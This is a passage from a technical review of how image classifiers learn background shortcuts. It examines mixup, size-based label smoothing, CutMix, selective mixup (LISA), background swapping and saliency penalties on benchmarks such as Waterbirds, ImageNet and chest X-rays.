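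The rare feature in this model is a core feature that replaces the common one, as in a black cow. A waterbird on land is different because the usual background of the other class appears at full strength alongside the bird. The result therefore gives some reason to expect mixup to help with unusual birds, but less reason to expect it to help with unusual backgrounds.

Chidambaram and Ge reconcile this result with their own by pointing out that the common and rare features are both fixed within a class. Only the noise around them varies, so favouring low variance means favouring the real features. Their theorem covers far more ways of choosing t and also compares mixup with weight decay, but it applies only to linear models. They add that in some settings with Gaussian data, mixup and ordinary training give the same solution. Across these papers, whether mixup helps depends mainly on which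 features vary together, and this is largely unmeasured in real photographs.

### Shortcuts as leading kernel eigenfunctions

More recent theory has focused on why networks learn shortcuts at all. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (Lim, Kim and Moon, 2026) uses the neural tangent kernel (NTK), which measures how much a training step on one image changes the network's output on another. In very wide networks, this kernel stays fixed during training, and its eigenfunctions split the output into independent patterns. The network learns patterns with larger eigenvalues faster.

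For a linear network on images that form clusters, such as waterbirds on water and waterbirds on land, Lim and colleagues show that larger clusters produce patterns with larger eigenvalues. When the clusters point in unrelated directions, they also obtain the weight of each cluster's pattern after training with squared error. For a cluster with a share π of the images, a centre at distance μ from zero and an average within-cluster variance V, the size of the weight is

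πμ / (V + πμ²)

If two clusters hold 95% and 5% of the images and μ = 1, both have a weight of 1 when V is zero, whatever their size. At V = 0.01 the weights are 0.99 and 0.83, and at V = 1 they are 0.49 and 0.05. The more the images vary within clusters, the more the majority dominates the finished network. A majority pattern in this model therefore gains when everything varies, whereas a shortcut in the theorems of Chidambaram and Ge gains when it varies less than the object.

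Puli and colleagues had earlier named the tendency towards large margins as a main cause of shortcut learning, and proposed penalising large outputs. Lim and colleagues prove that a very strong penalty of this kind only balances the features as squared error would, and squared error also favours the majority pattern. In the two-feature example, squared error is zero when every margin is exactly 1, which requires a background weight of 10 and an object weight of 0. Any strictly convex loss with its minimum at a finite margin, including label smoothing, has the same flaw on those data, so limiting confidence is not enough to remove a shortcut.

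Lim and colleagues tested a pre-trained ResNet-18 on Waterbirds and on CelebA, a collection of portraits, and found that the labels implied by the shortcut aligned better with the leading eigenfunctions than the true labels did. They chose these shortcut labels by inspecting the network's mistakes, so its predictions were likely to match them, but they measured the alignment separately. Their theory assumes linear networks, and their experiments did not include label smoothing or mixup, so any conclusion about these two methods rests on the similarity of the losses. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) extends the theory to a nonlinear rule, in which the label depends on whether two inputs agree.

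## Label smoothing scaled to the size of the object

Uniform label smoothing gives the true class the same target whether a training image shows a whole dog or only a patch of the park behind it. In *One Size Doesn't Fit All*, Krothapalli and Abbott (2020) made the target depend on how much of the image the object fills, so that a network learns to predict with less confidence when an image is mostly background. Adaptive label smoothing, as they call it, changes only the labels, but like a saliency penalty it requires the object's location. Krothapalli's doctoral thesis, *Regularization, Uncertainty Estimation and Out of Distribution Detection in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020), finished shortly before the paper, describes the same method and adds a test on unfamiliar classes.

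### Targets for two crops of one picture

Networks trained on ImageNet rarely see whole pictures. At each step, the program cuts a random rectangle out of a picture, resizes it and keeps the original label. Krothapalli and Abbott make the same cut in a mask of the object's bounding box. If the crop has width W and height H, and the visible part of the box has width w and height h, the amount of smoothing is

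ε = 1 − wh/(WH)

The target for the true class is 1 − ε, which is simply the share of the crop that the box fills. Each of the other K − 1 classes gets ε/(K − 1). For a picture of a dog and ImageNet's 1,000 classes, the targets are:

| Share of the crop filled by the box | Target for dog | Target for each other class | Largest possible fall in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.80 | 0.0002 | 5.0 |
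| 10% | 0.10 | 0.0009 | 0.37 |
| 0% | 0 | 0.0010 | 0.001 |

Ordinary training would use a target of 1 for all three crops, and uniform smoothing with ε = 0.1 would use about 0.9. Suppose the network gives dog a probability of 0.6 on the 10% crop. The derivative of the loss with respect to the dog logit is then −0.4 in ordinary training and −0.3 with uniform smoothing, so a gradient step makes the network more confident. With the size-based target, the derivative is +0.5, so the step makes the network less confident. The network should still rank dog first on this crop, because dog's target is 111 times that of any other class.

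The last column of the table shows how much a network could reduce its loss by identifying the class from whatever is visible. A network that spreads its probability evenly over 1,000 classes has a loss of ln 1,000, or 6.9, for any of these targets. Identifying the class from the grass alone could reduce that loss by 6.9 in ordinary training and by 5.9 with uniform smoothing. With size-based targets, the possible reduction is only 0.37 when the dog fills a tenth of the crop and almost nothing when the dog is missing. A background of constant strength also can't match a target that rises with the size of the object, which weakens the argument that smoothing favours a steady shortcut. On the 80% crop, however, the possible reduction is still 5.0, and the grass around the dog can contribute to it.

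The method therefore matters most if many crops show little of the object. Krothapalli and Abbott write that crops "occasionally" miss it, but give no frequency. Under a common setting, each crop covers between 8% and 100% of the picture. If the crops are square, a square object that fills 9% of the picture would be missing from about 24% of them if it were in a corner, but from fewer than 1% if it were in the middle. The bounding boxes in ImageNet's validation images fill 49% of the picture on average, and a centred square box of that size would overlap every such crop. Crops that show only background are therefore probably rare in ImageNet, though they may be common in collections with small objects near the edges.

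A box also overstates the size of a thin object. A heron with spread wings might span most of its box's width and height but cover few of the box's pixels, so its target would be high even though the crop was mostly sky.

Several other methods have similar names but do not use object size. *Regularization via Adaptive Pairwise Label Smoothing* (Guo, 2020) smooths the labels of pairs of training samples. *Class Adaptive Network Calibration* (Liu, 2023) adapts the smoothing to each class during training. *Model Calibration in Dense Classification with Adaptive Label Perturbation* (Liu, 2023) learns how much to perturb the labels of each sample, for tasks such as marking the most prominent object in a picture.

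### Accuracy and calibration on ImageNet

Only 38% of ImageNet's 1.28 million training images have bounding boxes, which left Krothapalli and Abbott with about 474,000. For their main comparison, they copied each image with several annotated objects once per object and covered the other objects with the average pixel colour, which gave 528,000 images with one object each. They trained a ResNet-50 for 300 epochs with each method.

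One of their baselines was CutMix, which pastes a rectangle from one training image into another and mixes the two labels by area. They tested on ImageNet's 50,000 validation images and on ImageNetV2, a newer set of photographs for the same classes. The table gives their results in per cent. Confidence is the probability of the predicted class, and the last two columns are for the ImageNet validation images. The weight γ blends the size-based target with the ordinary one, so γ = 1 is the full method and γ = 0 is ordinary training.

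| Training | Accuracy, ImageNet | Accuracy, ImageNetV2 | Average confidence | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 68.0 | 55.9 | 76.6 | 8.8 |
| Uniform smoothing | 68.7 | 56.3 | 64.7 | 5.1 |
| CutMix | 69.8 | 57.6 | 70.4 | 3.2 |
| Size-based, γ = 0.25 | 68.4 | 56.1 | 64.5 | 5.9 |
| Size-based, γ = 0.75 | 68.1 | 55.6 | 55.3 | 14.6 |
| Size-based, γ = 1 | 64.8 | 52.8 | 47.8 | 18.6 |
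| Size-based, γ = 1, plus object-free images | 63.7 | 51.5 | 48.0 | 17.4 |

The full method was 3.2 points less accurate than ordinary training and 3.9 points less accurate than uniform smoothing. Accuracy also fell with a ResNet-101, by 2.9 points compared with ordinary training, so the drop is not limited to one network. At γ = 0.75 the drop disappeared, but no version was more accurate than uniform smoothing, as Krothapalli acknowledges. The thesis mentions 20 trained classifiers and lists 20 combinations of method and data, so each result there apparently comes from a single run. Differences of a few tenths of a point may therefore be due to chance.

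A network is *calibrated* if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that it is right about 70% of the time when its confidence is 70%. Calibration error is the average gap between the two, calculated here over 100 ranges of confidence. The full method had more than twice the calibration error of ordinary training. The ordinary network was overconfident by about 9 points on average, while the full method's network was underconfident by 17. Krothapalli and Abbott accept this because they want confidence to reflect the size of the object instead of the chance of being right. That may be a reasonable aim, but a user who reads the output as the probability of being correct would be worse off.

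They emphasise a different measure, the average confidence of wrong answers, which fell from 54.9% with ordinary training to 24.6% with the full method. But the average confidence of correct answers also fell, from 86.8% to 60.4%. The gap in confidence between correct and wrong answers was 36 points with the full method, 35 with uniform smoothing and 32 with ordinary training, so most of the improvement on wrong answers comes from lower confidence on all answers.

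It is also unclear how closely the network's confidence follows the size of the object in individual images. On average, the confidence differed from the box's share of the picture by 0.24, compared with 0.42 for ordinary training. If the shares were spread evenly between 0 and 1, a network that always had a confidence of 0.49 would differ by about 0.25. Shuffling the size-based targets among the images would be a useful control, because it would keep the amount of smoothing the same but remove the information about size.

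### Confidence when the object is missing

For a more direct test of reliance on context, Krothapalli and Abbott covered every annotated object in the 50,000 validation images with the average pixel colour. The networks in this test had learned from the 474,000 images with boxes, without any covered objects. The results are again in per cent:

| Training | Accuracy, intact images | Confidence, intact images | Accuracy, object removed | Confidence, object removed |
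|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 66.9 | 77.1 | 6.3 | 29.8 |
| Uniform smoothing | 69.1 | 64.3 | 6.2 | 20.6 |
| CutMix | 68.9 | 68.7 | 9.2 | 20.1 |
| Size-based, γ = 1 | 65.5 | 48.0 | 4.7 | 1.9 |

The full method achieved its aim here. Removing the object cut the average confidence of the network trained with it by a factor of 25, compared with factors of about 3 for the other networks, so a general lowering of confidence can't explain the result. A system that ignored predictions below a confidence threshold would reject nearly all of these images.

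Accuracy changed much less. With the object removed, the network still classified 4.7% of the images correctly, which is 47 times the rate of guessing and three quarters of the rate after ordinary training. Some of these correct predictions may have come from the shape of the covered rectangle, which still indicates the object's size and proportions. But the network probably also still associated backgrounds with classes, and its predictions from them just had lower confidence.

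Krothapalli and Abbott do not report this test for γ below 1, even though γ = 0.75 was the setting that avoided the loss of accuracy. At that setting, a crop without any of the object still has a target of 0.25 for its original class. In one example from Krothapalli, the top probability for a picture without its object was 0.244 after ordinary training, 0.055 with uniform smoothing and 0.002 with the full method. At γ = 0.25 it was 0.104, higher than with uniform smoothing. This is only one picture, but a setting that keeps ordinary accuracy might also lose much of the low confidence on backgrounds.

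### Object detection, OpenImages and unfamiliar classes

Krothapalli and Abbott also tested whether the features learned on ImageNet helped with object detection, where a network has to draw a box around each object and name it. They fine-tuned the ResNet-50s on MS COCO, a collection of everyday scenes, and measured average precision, which rewards correct classes and well-placed boxes. The full method scored 31.1, compared with 29.0 for ordinary training, 30.4 for uniform smoothing and 31.2 for CutMix, which uses no boxes in pre-training. The gain over ordinary training is plausible, because a network that has to estimate how much of a crop the object fills learns something about where the object ends. But the gain doesn't show that the network ignores the background when it chooses a class.

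The results were much worse on OpenImages, which has about seven objects per picture. Krothapalli and Abbott trained on 480 of its classes. The full method was 39.2% accurate on the validation images, while ordinary training reached 55.2% and uniform smoothing 55.4%. After fine-tuning on MS COCO, its average precision was also the lowest of the networks trained on OpenImages, at 24.3 compared with 29.5 for ordinary training. Krothapalli and Abbott blame the very uneven class sizes and, for detection, the shorter training. But the other networks had the same data and training length, so these factors can't explain the difference on their own. Small objects are a more likely cause, because the method gives the true class a very low target when the object is small. With γ = 0.25, accuracy recovered to 55.6% and average precision to 30.4.

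Krothapalli also tested on 50,000 images from 1,000 classes outside the standard ImageNet set. Here "out of distribution" means unfamiliar objects, not changed backgrounds. Ideally, a network would be confident on familiar classes and unsure on new ones. With uniform smoothing, confidence was above 0.25 for 86% of familiar images and 66% of unfamiliar ones. The full method lowered both figures by similar amounts, to 63% and 46%. Raising the 0.25 threshold for the network with uniform smoothing might have had much the same effect.

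Direct training on unfamiliar images worked better. In one experiment with γ = 0.75, 5% of the training samples came from half of the new classes and had equal targets for all 1,000 known classes. The share of unfamiliar images above the threshold fell from 54% to 29%, while the share of familiar images fell only from 74% to 70%. Both networks had also trained on pictures without objects, but those pictures alone had hardly changed either share.

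### The cost of boxes

Restricting training to images with boxes lowered accuracy more than the new targets did. With ordinary training, a ResNet-50 reached 76.9% on all 1.28 million ImageNet images but only 66.9% on the 474,000 boxed images. When trained on all the images, it also had a higher average precision on MS COCO than the full size-based method, at 32.3 compared with 31.1. Anyone who has a large collection with few boxes would therefore do better on these measures to use all of it with ordinary labels. Krothapalli and Abbott did not try the possible compromise of using size-based targets for the boxed images and uniform smoothing for the rest. Training also took longer, at about 74 hours instead of 48 on the same type of machine.

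### No test with swapped backgrounds

Krothapalli and Abbott did not test their networks on images with swapped backgrounds, and no later work appears to have done so for size-based smoothing. Accuracy fell by 12 points from the original validation images to ImageNetV2 with both ordinary training and the full method, but ImageNetV2 can't replace such a test because its photographs were not chosen to break the link between background and class. It has therefore not yet been shown that networks that are less confident on images without an object are also more accurate when the object appears in front of an unusual background.

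A network could become less confident without becoming more accurate on swapped backgrounds. In the made-up calculation from the first section, the background outweighs the bird, so the wrong class wins when the background is swapped. The network could meet a low target for a small bird by dividing all its logits by ten, which would reduce its confidence but leave the wrong class ahead. But with low targets, crops that show mostly background no longer give the network much reason to associate that background with a class, so accuracy on swapped backgrounds might improve. Existing results don't settle which effect is stronger.

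The simplest test would be to run the existing ImageNet networks on ImageNet-9 and compare their background gaps. Training directly on smaller sets of classes would require some care, because the true class has the highest target only if the box fills more than 1/K of the crop. On Waterbirds, with two classes, a waterbird that filled 30% of a crop would have a target of 0.3 for waterbird and 0.7 for landbird. On the camera traps, with 15 classes, each wrong class would have a higher target than the true one whenever the animal filled less than 6.7% of the crop. Krothapalli and Abbott suggest adjusting γ when there are few classes. With two classes, any γ below 0.5 keeps the true class's target the highest in every crop, but also keeps it above 0.5 when the bird is missing from the crop.

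## Mixup on Waterbirds and other shifted test sets

In Chang and colleagues' experiments, mixup changed accuracy on flipped Waterbirds images by less than the noise. In other tests on shifted images, results ranged from a gain of 12 points to a loss of more than 50, but the largest changes came from experiments that combined mixup with other augmentations.

### Mixup, CutMix and colour changes together

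The largest losses come from the study of background swapping that Roder and Schweighofer published in June 2026. One of their baselines adds three things to ordinary training: mixup, CutMix (pasting a patch of one image into another) and random colour changes. They trained a pre-trained ResNet-50 on Waterbirds with and without the 240 minority images and tested it on all four groups. The accuracies below are in per cent, averaged over five runs, with standard deviations in brackets:

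| Accuracy | Ordinary training | With the three augmentations |
|---|---|---|
| Worst group, with minority images | 74.9 (3.3) | 74.3 (2.3) |
| Overall, with minority images | 93.6 (0.4) | 87.4 (1.0) |
| Worst group, without minority images | 33.4 (4.4) | 15.9 (2.7) |
| Overall, without minority images | 68.4 (1.9) | 61.5 (1.2) |

With minority images in the training set, worst-group accuracy barely changed, but overall accuracy fell by 6.2 points, about 13 standard errors. The extra errors must therefore be mostly in other groups, probably among landbirds on water, which make up 39% of the test images. If both networks classified every bird on its usual background correctly, and waterbirds on land were the worst group, accuracy on landbirds on water would have fallen from about 91% to 75%. Such a fall does not change worst-group accuracy as long as another group is still worse.

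Without minority images, both measures fell. If the network again classified every bird on its usual background correctly, its accuracy on birds shown against the opposite background dropped from about 37% to 23%. A network that used only the background would score zero on those images.

Roder and Schweighofer had expected the augmentations to help. They report similar validation accuracy with and without the augmentations, which they take to rule out underfitting, and suspect that the augmentations make the network rely more on the background. Half of the standard Waterbirds validation images show birds on mismatched backgrounds, so if they used those images, the six-point fall should appear in validation accuracy too. The similar accuracy would make sense if their validation images mostly had the usual pairings.

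The harm was much less clear with a vision transformer. Worst-group accuracy rose from 63.1% to 66.0% with minority images and fell from 21.4% to 19.4% without them, but both changes are within the noise. Roder and Schweighofer did not retune the settings for this network, so the comparison is rougher than the one with ResNet-50.

None of these results isolates the effect of mixup, because the three augmentations were always used together and any of them could have caused the damage. Random colour changes, for instance, make plumage colour a less reliable cue.

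### Dog breeds and background swapping

The same augmentations hurt performance even more on Spawrious, a dataset of computer-generated images of four dog breeds in six settings, such as desert, jungle and snow. In its one-to-one tasks, 90% of each breed's training images show a background specific to that breed, and the rest show one that all four breeds share. The test images pair the breeds with different backgrounds. In the many-to-many tasks, two breeds share one pair of backgrounds and the other two share another, and the test images swap the pairs.

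Roder and Schweighofer's own method, AutoBackSwap, trains the classifier on images with swapped backgrounds. For Waterbirds, one person spent just over four hours marking which patches of 287 training images contained the bird. A small network learned from these to find the birds in all the training images, and a generative network filled in the background where the birds had been. The program then pasted each bird, slightly rotated, moved or resized, onto a randomly chosen background.

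The table gives worst-group accuracies in per cent. The models in the last three rows were not trained on either dataset. CLIP matches pictures to class names, SAM3 outlines named objects, and Qwen3-VL answers questions about pictures.

| Method | Waterbirds, with minority | Waterbirds, without | One-to-one: easy | Medium | Hard | Many-to-many: easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
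| Ordinary training | 74.9 | 33.4 | 89.1 | 34.5 | 71.7 | 81.1 | 50.7 | 51.3 |
| Three augmentations | 74.3 | 15.9 | 31.6 | 11.3 | 25.9 | 50.9 | 28.5 | 19.6 |
| Chang and colleagues' method, rerun | 85.7 | 79.1 | 93.3 | 70.4 | 74.9 | 89.5 | 77.8 | 66.7 |
| Background swapping | 93.0 | 92.2 | 88.9 | 72.5 | 81.4 | 92.6 | 78.0 | 64.3 |
| CLIP | 31.5 | 31.5 | 79.6 | 90.3 | 79.6 | 92.4 | 87.2 | 79.9 |
| SAM3 | 38.0 | 38.0 | 59.9 | 51.4 | 59.9 | 59.7 | 51.2 | 64.0 |
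| Qwen3-VL | 70.6 | 70.6 | 72.8 | 85.7 | 73.4 | 85.7 | 81.8 | 73.8 |

On Spawrious, the three augmentations lowered worst-group accuracy by 22 to 58 points. On Spurious Vehicles, a similar set of generated pictures with four types of vehicle, they lowered overall accuracy from 37.9% to 11.8%. This is below the 25% expected from guessing, so the network was evidently choosing a class by the setting, which now matched the wrong class.

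Background swapping works almost as well without minority images because it creates the missing combinations itself. Its advantage on Waterbirds may come partly from the test images also being birds pasted onto new backgrounds. On Spawrious, whose images are not paste-ups, Chang and colleagues' older method comes closer, leading on two tasks while background swapping leads on four. The older method also had full outlines of the objects, while background swapping learned from coarse patches in 400 images.

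The scores of the untrained models are harder to interpret. CLIP classified only 60.0% of all Waterbirds test images correctly, whereas always answering "landbird" would give 78%. Its low score may therefore reflect trouble with the unusual categories "landbird" and "waterbird" as well as reliance on the background. On Spawrious, where the classes are familiar dog breeds, CLIP had a higher worst-group accuracy than any of the trained networks on three tasks. Roder and Schweighofer told Qwen3-VL to ignore the background and report that its performance dropped significantly without that instruction.

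### Mixup and CutMix tested separately

Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2022), in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, tested mixup and CutMix separately on Waterbirds. With ordinary training, a ResNet-50 had a worst-group accuracy of 73.9%. Mixup raised this to 75.7%, while CutMix lowered it to 47.4%. CutMix is therefore a more likely cause than mixup of the losses in Roder and Schweighofer's experiments, although the three augmentations may interact.

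CutMix sets the target by the area of the pasted patch, whatever the patch contains. If a patch of open lake from a waterbird picture covers 40% of a landbird picture, the target for waterbird is 0.4 even though no waterbird is visible, so the network has to associate the water with that class. Li and colleagues similarly argue that a network that learns to predict classes in proportion to area gives a large background more influence than a small object. This explanation fits Krothapalli and Abbott's test with covered objects, where CutMix gave the highest accuracy from the background alone.

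Mixup had only a small effect in this test, but the mixing was very weak. Li and colleagues drew t from Beta(0.05, 0.05), which gives one of the two images more than 90% of the weight in about nine in ten draws. They also chose when to stop training based on worst-group accuracy on validation images, which favours networks that rely less on the background.

### Images with two shortcuts

Li and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether a method that reduces one shortcut strengthens another. They built UrbanCars, a set of images that each show a car on a background with a second object beside it. The task is to tell urban cars, such as sedans, from country cars, such as pickup trucks. In the training set, 95% of each type of car have a matching background, such as an alley or a forest road, and independently 95% have a matching object, such as a fire hydrant or a cow. Both the background and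 the object mismatch the car in only 0.25% of training images.

The gaps below are the drops from in-distribution accuracy, in points, when one or both cues are unusual, averaged over six runs.

| Measure | Ordinary training | Mixup | CutMix | Chang and colleagues' altered images | Last Layer Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| In-distribution accuracy (%) | 97.6 | 98.3 | 96.6 | 96.8 | 96.7 |
| Gap, unusual background | 15.3 | 12.6 | 45.0 | 16.0 | 2.1 |
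| Gap, unusual object | 11.2 | 9.3 | 4.8 | −0.4 | 2.7 |
| Gap, both unusual | 69.2 | 61.8 | 86.5 | 19.4 | 5.9 |

CutMix reduced reliance on the second object but tripled the background gap. Mixup reduced both gaps slightly, but its accuracy when both cues were unusual was still only 36.5%, below the 50% expected from guessing between two classes. Chang and colleagues' method, which here covered the cars with grey boxes and replaced the background with noise, removed the object gap but left the background gap nearly unchanged.

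Li and colleagues' own method, Last Layer Ensemble, trains several final layers on one network, each on images with a different cue altered, and combines their outputs according to which alteration a test image seems to have. Its gaps are much smaller than mixup's, but it requires knowing both shortcuts beforehand. On UrbanCars it also uses outlines of the car and the second object.

Li and colleagues also found a shortcut in ImageNet itself. Many training images of cartons have a Chinese watermark across the middle, and adding a similar watermark to all validation images lowered a ResNet-50's accuracy from 76.1% to 49.4%. They measured reliance on the watermark, on texture and, using ImageNet-9, on the background. When they trained whole networks, mixup did not increase reliance on any of the three. The background gap was 5.1 points with mixup, 5.5 with ordinary training and 6.3 with CutMix.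 The accuracy drop from the watermark shrank with mixup, from 26.6 points to 18.6 in one table and 12.3 in another. They do not explain why the tables differ.

In a second experiment, Li and colleagues retrained only the final layer of an ordinary network. Mixup now increased the background gap from 5.2 to 5.6 points, and the watermark raised accuracy on cartons by 34 points instead of 30. They count both as strengthened shortcuts, but the changes are tiny, about 17 of 4,050 test images for the first and two of the 50 carton images for the second. Because only the final layer was retrained, mixup also could not change the features that the rest of the network computes. There is good evidence that reducing one shortcut strengthened another for CutMix, but not for mixup.

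### Choosing which images to mix

Random mixup usually preserves the link between background and label. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Out-of-Distribution Robustness via Selective Augmentation*, proposed choosing pairs that break this link. Their method, called LISA, works as follows on Waterbirds:

1. Draw a batch of training images and a mixing weight t.
2. Choose one of two pairing rules at random, each with probability one half.
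3. Under the first rule, pair each image with one of the same class on the other background. Under the second, pair it with one of the other class on the same background.
4. Average the images and their labels with weight t, and take an ordinary training step.

For example, the first rule might mix a waterbird on water, with weight 0.7, and a waterbird on land, with weight 0.3. The mixed background is 70% water, but the target for waterbird is 1. A network that output the share of water, 0.7, would have a loss of 0.36, while one that recognised both birds could have a loss close to zero.

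The second rule might mix a landbird on water with weight 0.8 and a waterbird on water with weight 0.2. The target for landbird is 0.8, but the background is all water and would look the same if the weights were reversed. A network that used only the background could do no better than output 0.5 for such pairs, with a loss of 0.69. A network that recognised the birds and their weights could reduce the loss to 0.50. Selective pairing should also weaken the effect in Chidambaram and Ge's theorem, where random mixup favours a steady background because it indicates t consistently.

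Random mixup also produces such pairs, but rarely. In the Waterbirds training set, about 6% of random pairs combine images of the same class on different backgrounds, and about 3% combine images of different classes on the same background. LISA uses only these two kinds of pairs.

Yao and colleagues compared LISA with several alternatives. *Upweighting* gives images from small groups more influence, and in-group mixup blends only images with the same class and background. The results are in per cent:

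| Training on Waterbirds | Worst group | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 63.7 | 97.0 |
| Plain mixup | 56.2 | 81.0 |
| In-group mixup | 68.0 | 88.7 |
| Upweighting | 88.0 | 95.1 |
| Plain mixup and upweighting | 85.6 | 92.1 |
| In-group mixup and upweighting | 87.1 | 91.4 |
| Group distributionally robust optimisation | 90.6 | 91.8 |
| LISA | 89.2 | 91.8 |

LISA's worst-group accuracy is 33 points above plain mixup but only 1.2 above upweighting, which does no mixing. Adding plain mixup to upweighting lowered worst-group accuracy by 2.4 points. Some of the average accuracies may not be comparable. A fall from 97.0% with ordinary training to 81.0% with mixup would be surprising if both averages were weighted by the training proportions, since Chang and colleagues' mixup network kept 98.4% accuracy on the usual pairings. An unweighted average for mixup would explain the fall. The worst-group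 accuracy of 63.7% for ordinary training also matches the figure Sagawa and colleagues reported after their wider search, so it may not come from a new run.

A second measure also suggests that plain mixup does harm. Yao and colleagues calculated the divergence between the logit distributions on the two backgrounds within each class, where zero would mean that the background made no difference. The divergence was 1.89 with ordinary training, 2.91 with plain mixup and 0.13 with LISA.

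The gains were smaller on photographs from MetaShift, where the test backgrounds do not occur in training. Worst-group accuracy was 52.1% with ordinary training, 51.3% with plain mixup and 54.2% with LISA. LISA's advantage over ordinary training grew from 1.2 points on the test backgrounds most like the training ones to 4.3 points on the least similar.

Yao and colleagues also prove, for a linear model with normally distributed features, that LISA has a lower worst-group error than ordinary training or plain mixup when the background is strongly tied to the label. The proof requires many more minority images than features. Waterbirds has 56 images of waterbirds on land, whereas the last hidden layer of a ResNet-50 has 2,048 features, so the theorem offers little assurance that LISA will have the lower error on that dataset.

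### Selective mixup and resampling

Every LISA pair on Waterbirds contains exactly one minority image. Counted by mixing weight, minority images therefore make up half of the training data instead of 5%. The shares of the four groups follow from the sizes of the training groups, in per cent:

| Pairing rule | Landbirds on land | Landbirds on water | Waterbirds on land | Waterbirds on water |
|---|---|---|---|---|
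| Random pairs, or no mixing | 73.0 | 3.8 | 1.2 | 22.0 |
| Same class, other background | 38.4 | 38.4 | 11.6 | 11.6 |
| Same background, other class | 37.1 | 12.9 | 37.1 | 12.9 |
| LISA, half of each | 37.7 | 25.7 | 24.3 | 12.3 |

Each of the 56 waterbirds on land counts about 21 times as much as in ordinary training. Either pairing rule alone also makes the background useless for predicting the class. Under the second rule, for example, half of the images on each background are waterbirds.

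In *Selective Mixup Helps with Distribution Shifts, But Not (Only) because of Mixup*, Teney, Wang and Abbasnejad (2023) tested whether this resampling explains the improvement. They chose pairs by the same rules but put both images in the batch unmixed, then randomly dropped half the images to keep the batch size the same. Any difference from ordinary training must come from the choice of images. They ran each method with nine random seeds.

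On Waterbirds, the pairing rules ranked in a similar order with and without mixing. The best form of selective mixup did no better than sampling the four groups equally often without mixing. Teney and colleagues conclude that selective mixup's success on this dataset is entirely due to resampling. This agrees with the small difference between LISA and upweighting in Yao and colleagues' own table.

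Plain mixup again did worse than ordinary training in these experiments. Teney and colleagues drew the mixing weight t from Beta(2, 2), which gives one image more than 90% of the weight in fewer than 6% of draws. Chang and colleagues found slight gains with α = 0.1, as did Li and colleagues with α = 0.05. Stronger mixing may therefore do more harm, but none of these experiments varied α alone over that range.

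Mixing did help on Yearbook, a set of school portraits from different periods, to be classified as male or female. Mixing images of the same class, which leaves the class proportions unchanged, clearly improved accuracy on periods outside the training set. Combining it with equal sampling of the classes gave the best result. The mixing in selective mixup can therefore help by itself, though no such benefit appeared on Waterbirds.

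Resampling also helps only if the test data are more balanced than the training data, as they are in many benchmarks. If 95% of the birds in the test data still appear on their usual backgrounds, giving half of the training weight to the exceptions may lower average accuracy.

LISA requires a background label for every training image, at least in the form used on Waterbirds. It also requires minority images, because neither pairing rule produces any pairs if every waterbird in the training set is on water and every landbird is on land. Upweighting and equal sampling also fail without minority images, but background swapping still works.

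In *Mitigating Shortcut Learning with InterpoLated Learning*, Korakakis, Vlachos and Weller (2025) remove the need for group labels. They first train a small auxiliary network on the task. The examples this network misclassifies count as the minority. The method then blends each majority example's internal representation with that of a minority example of the same class. They tested it only on text, such as toxic comments and pairs of sentences, so whether it reduces reliance on image backgrounds is unknown.

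### Unseen contexts in the NICO++ challenge

The strongest result in favour of mixup comes from the winning entry to a 2022 competition on out-of-distribution images, described in *Bag of Tricks for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2022) trained on 88,866 photographs of 60 classes from the NICO++ collection and found that the most effective combination of augmentations was mixup, CutMix, label smoothing and random augmentation, which applies randomly chosen changes such as rotation.

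Training used label smoothing with ε = 0.1 and applied either mixup or CutMix to each batch, with equal probability. Adding mixup and CutMix raised accuracy on the public test set from 64.3% to 76.5%, the largest gain of any step. Random augmentation added another 2.4 points. The final entry used larger images, longer training and a vote across several networks, and reached 88.2% on the public test set and 75.7% on the private one.

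The test photographs in this competition show the classes in contexts that do not occur in training, but all classes share the same set of contexts. Context is therefore a weak predictor of class during training, and a new context does not systematically push the classifier toward a wrong class, as water behind a landbird does on flipped Waterbirds. CutMix's tendency to tie scenery to labels does more harm on Waterbirds, because scenery and label are strongly linked in the training data.

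Much of the gain may also come from better recognition in general. Chen and colleagues trained for 300 passes through the data with a strategy meant for networks without pre-training, so overfitting was a serious risk. They do not report accuracy on new images from the training contexts, which would show whether the augmentations helped more in unfamiliar contexts. They also report only a joint figure for Mixup and CutMix, and no separate figure for label smoothing.

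Yao and colleagues similarly found that plain mixup did better than ordinary training and LISA on data without a shortcut, but LISA did best on data with one.

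## Saliency penalties on chest X-rays

Chang and colleagues found that a strong saliency penalty could improve a network's saliency maps on bird pictures while lowering its accuracy. Viviano and colleagues had earlier found a similar mismatch on chest X-rays, where lettering in the corner of a scan or the patient's position can predict disease at one hospital but mislead the network at another. They began with the common assumption that a network generalises better when its saliency map highlights the regions a doctor would examine, but their experiments made them doubt it.

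They trained a ResNet-18 in six ways, with ten random seeds each. Besides ordinary training, they tried the two gradient penalties RRR and GradMask, which discourage sensitivity to pixels outside a mask. The other three methods use masked images, in which the program randomly shuffles the pixels outside the mask:

- *Masked training* uses only masked images for training and whole images for testing.
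- The *adversarial method* adds a second network that tries to tell from the classifier's internal activations whether an image was masked. The classifier learns to fool it.
- *ActDiff*, short for activation difference, directly penalises the distance between the activations for the whole image and those for its masked copy.

If h(x) is the list of activations in a late layer, the ActDiff loss is

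cross-entropy + λ‖h(x) − h(x_masked)‖

If this distance is zero, shuffling the background can't change the network's output on that image. Unlike a gradient penalty, ActDiff tests a large change to the background.

### Counting crosses beside a marker

In the first task, the network has to tell whether an artificial image contains one cross or two. The crosses can appear anywhere, but each of the 500 training images also has a small box in a bottom corner. The box is on the left when there is one cross and on the right when there are two. In the validation and test images, the box positions are reversed.

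With ordinary training, the network quickly reached an AUC of 0 on the reversed images, meaning it ranked every pair of one-cross and two-cross images in the wrong order. Guessing would give 0.5. ActDiff, the adversarial method and masked training all learned to count the crosses, though the adversarial method was much harder to train. RRR and GradMask stopped the network from relying on the box, but training was unstable and the network never reached the best possible accuracy.

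Better saliency maps were associated with higher AUC on this task. The task favours a saliency penalty because the box is small and never overlaps the masks around the crosses.

### Disease linked to hospital or camera view

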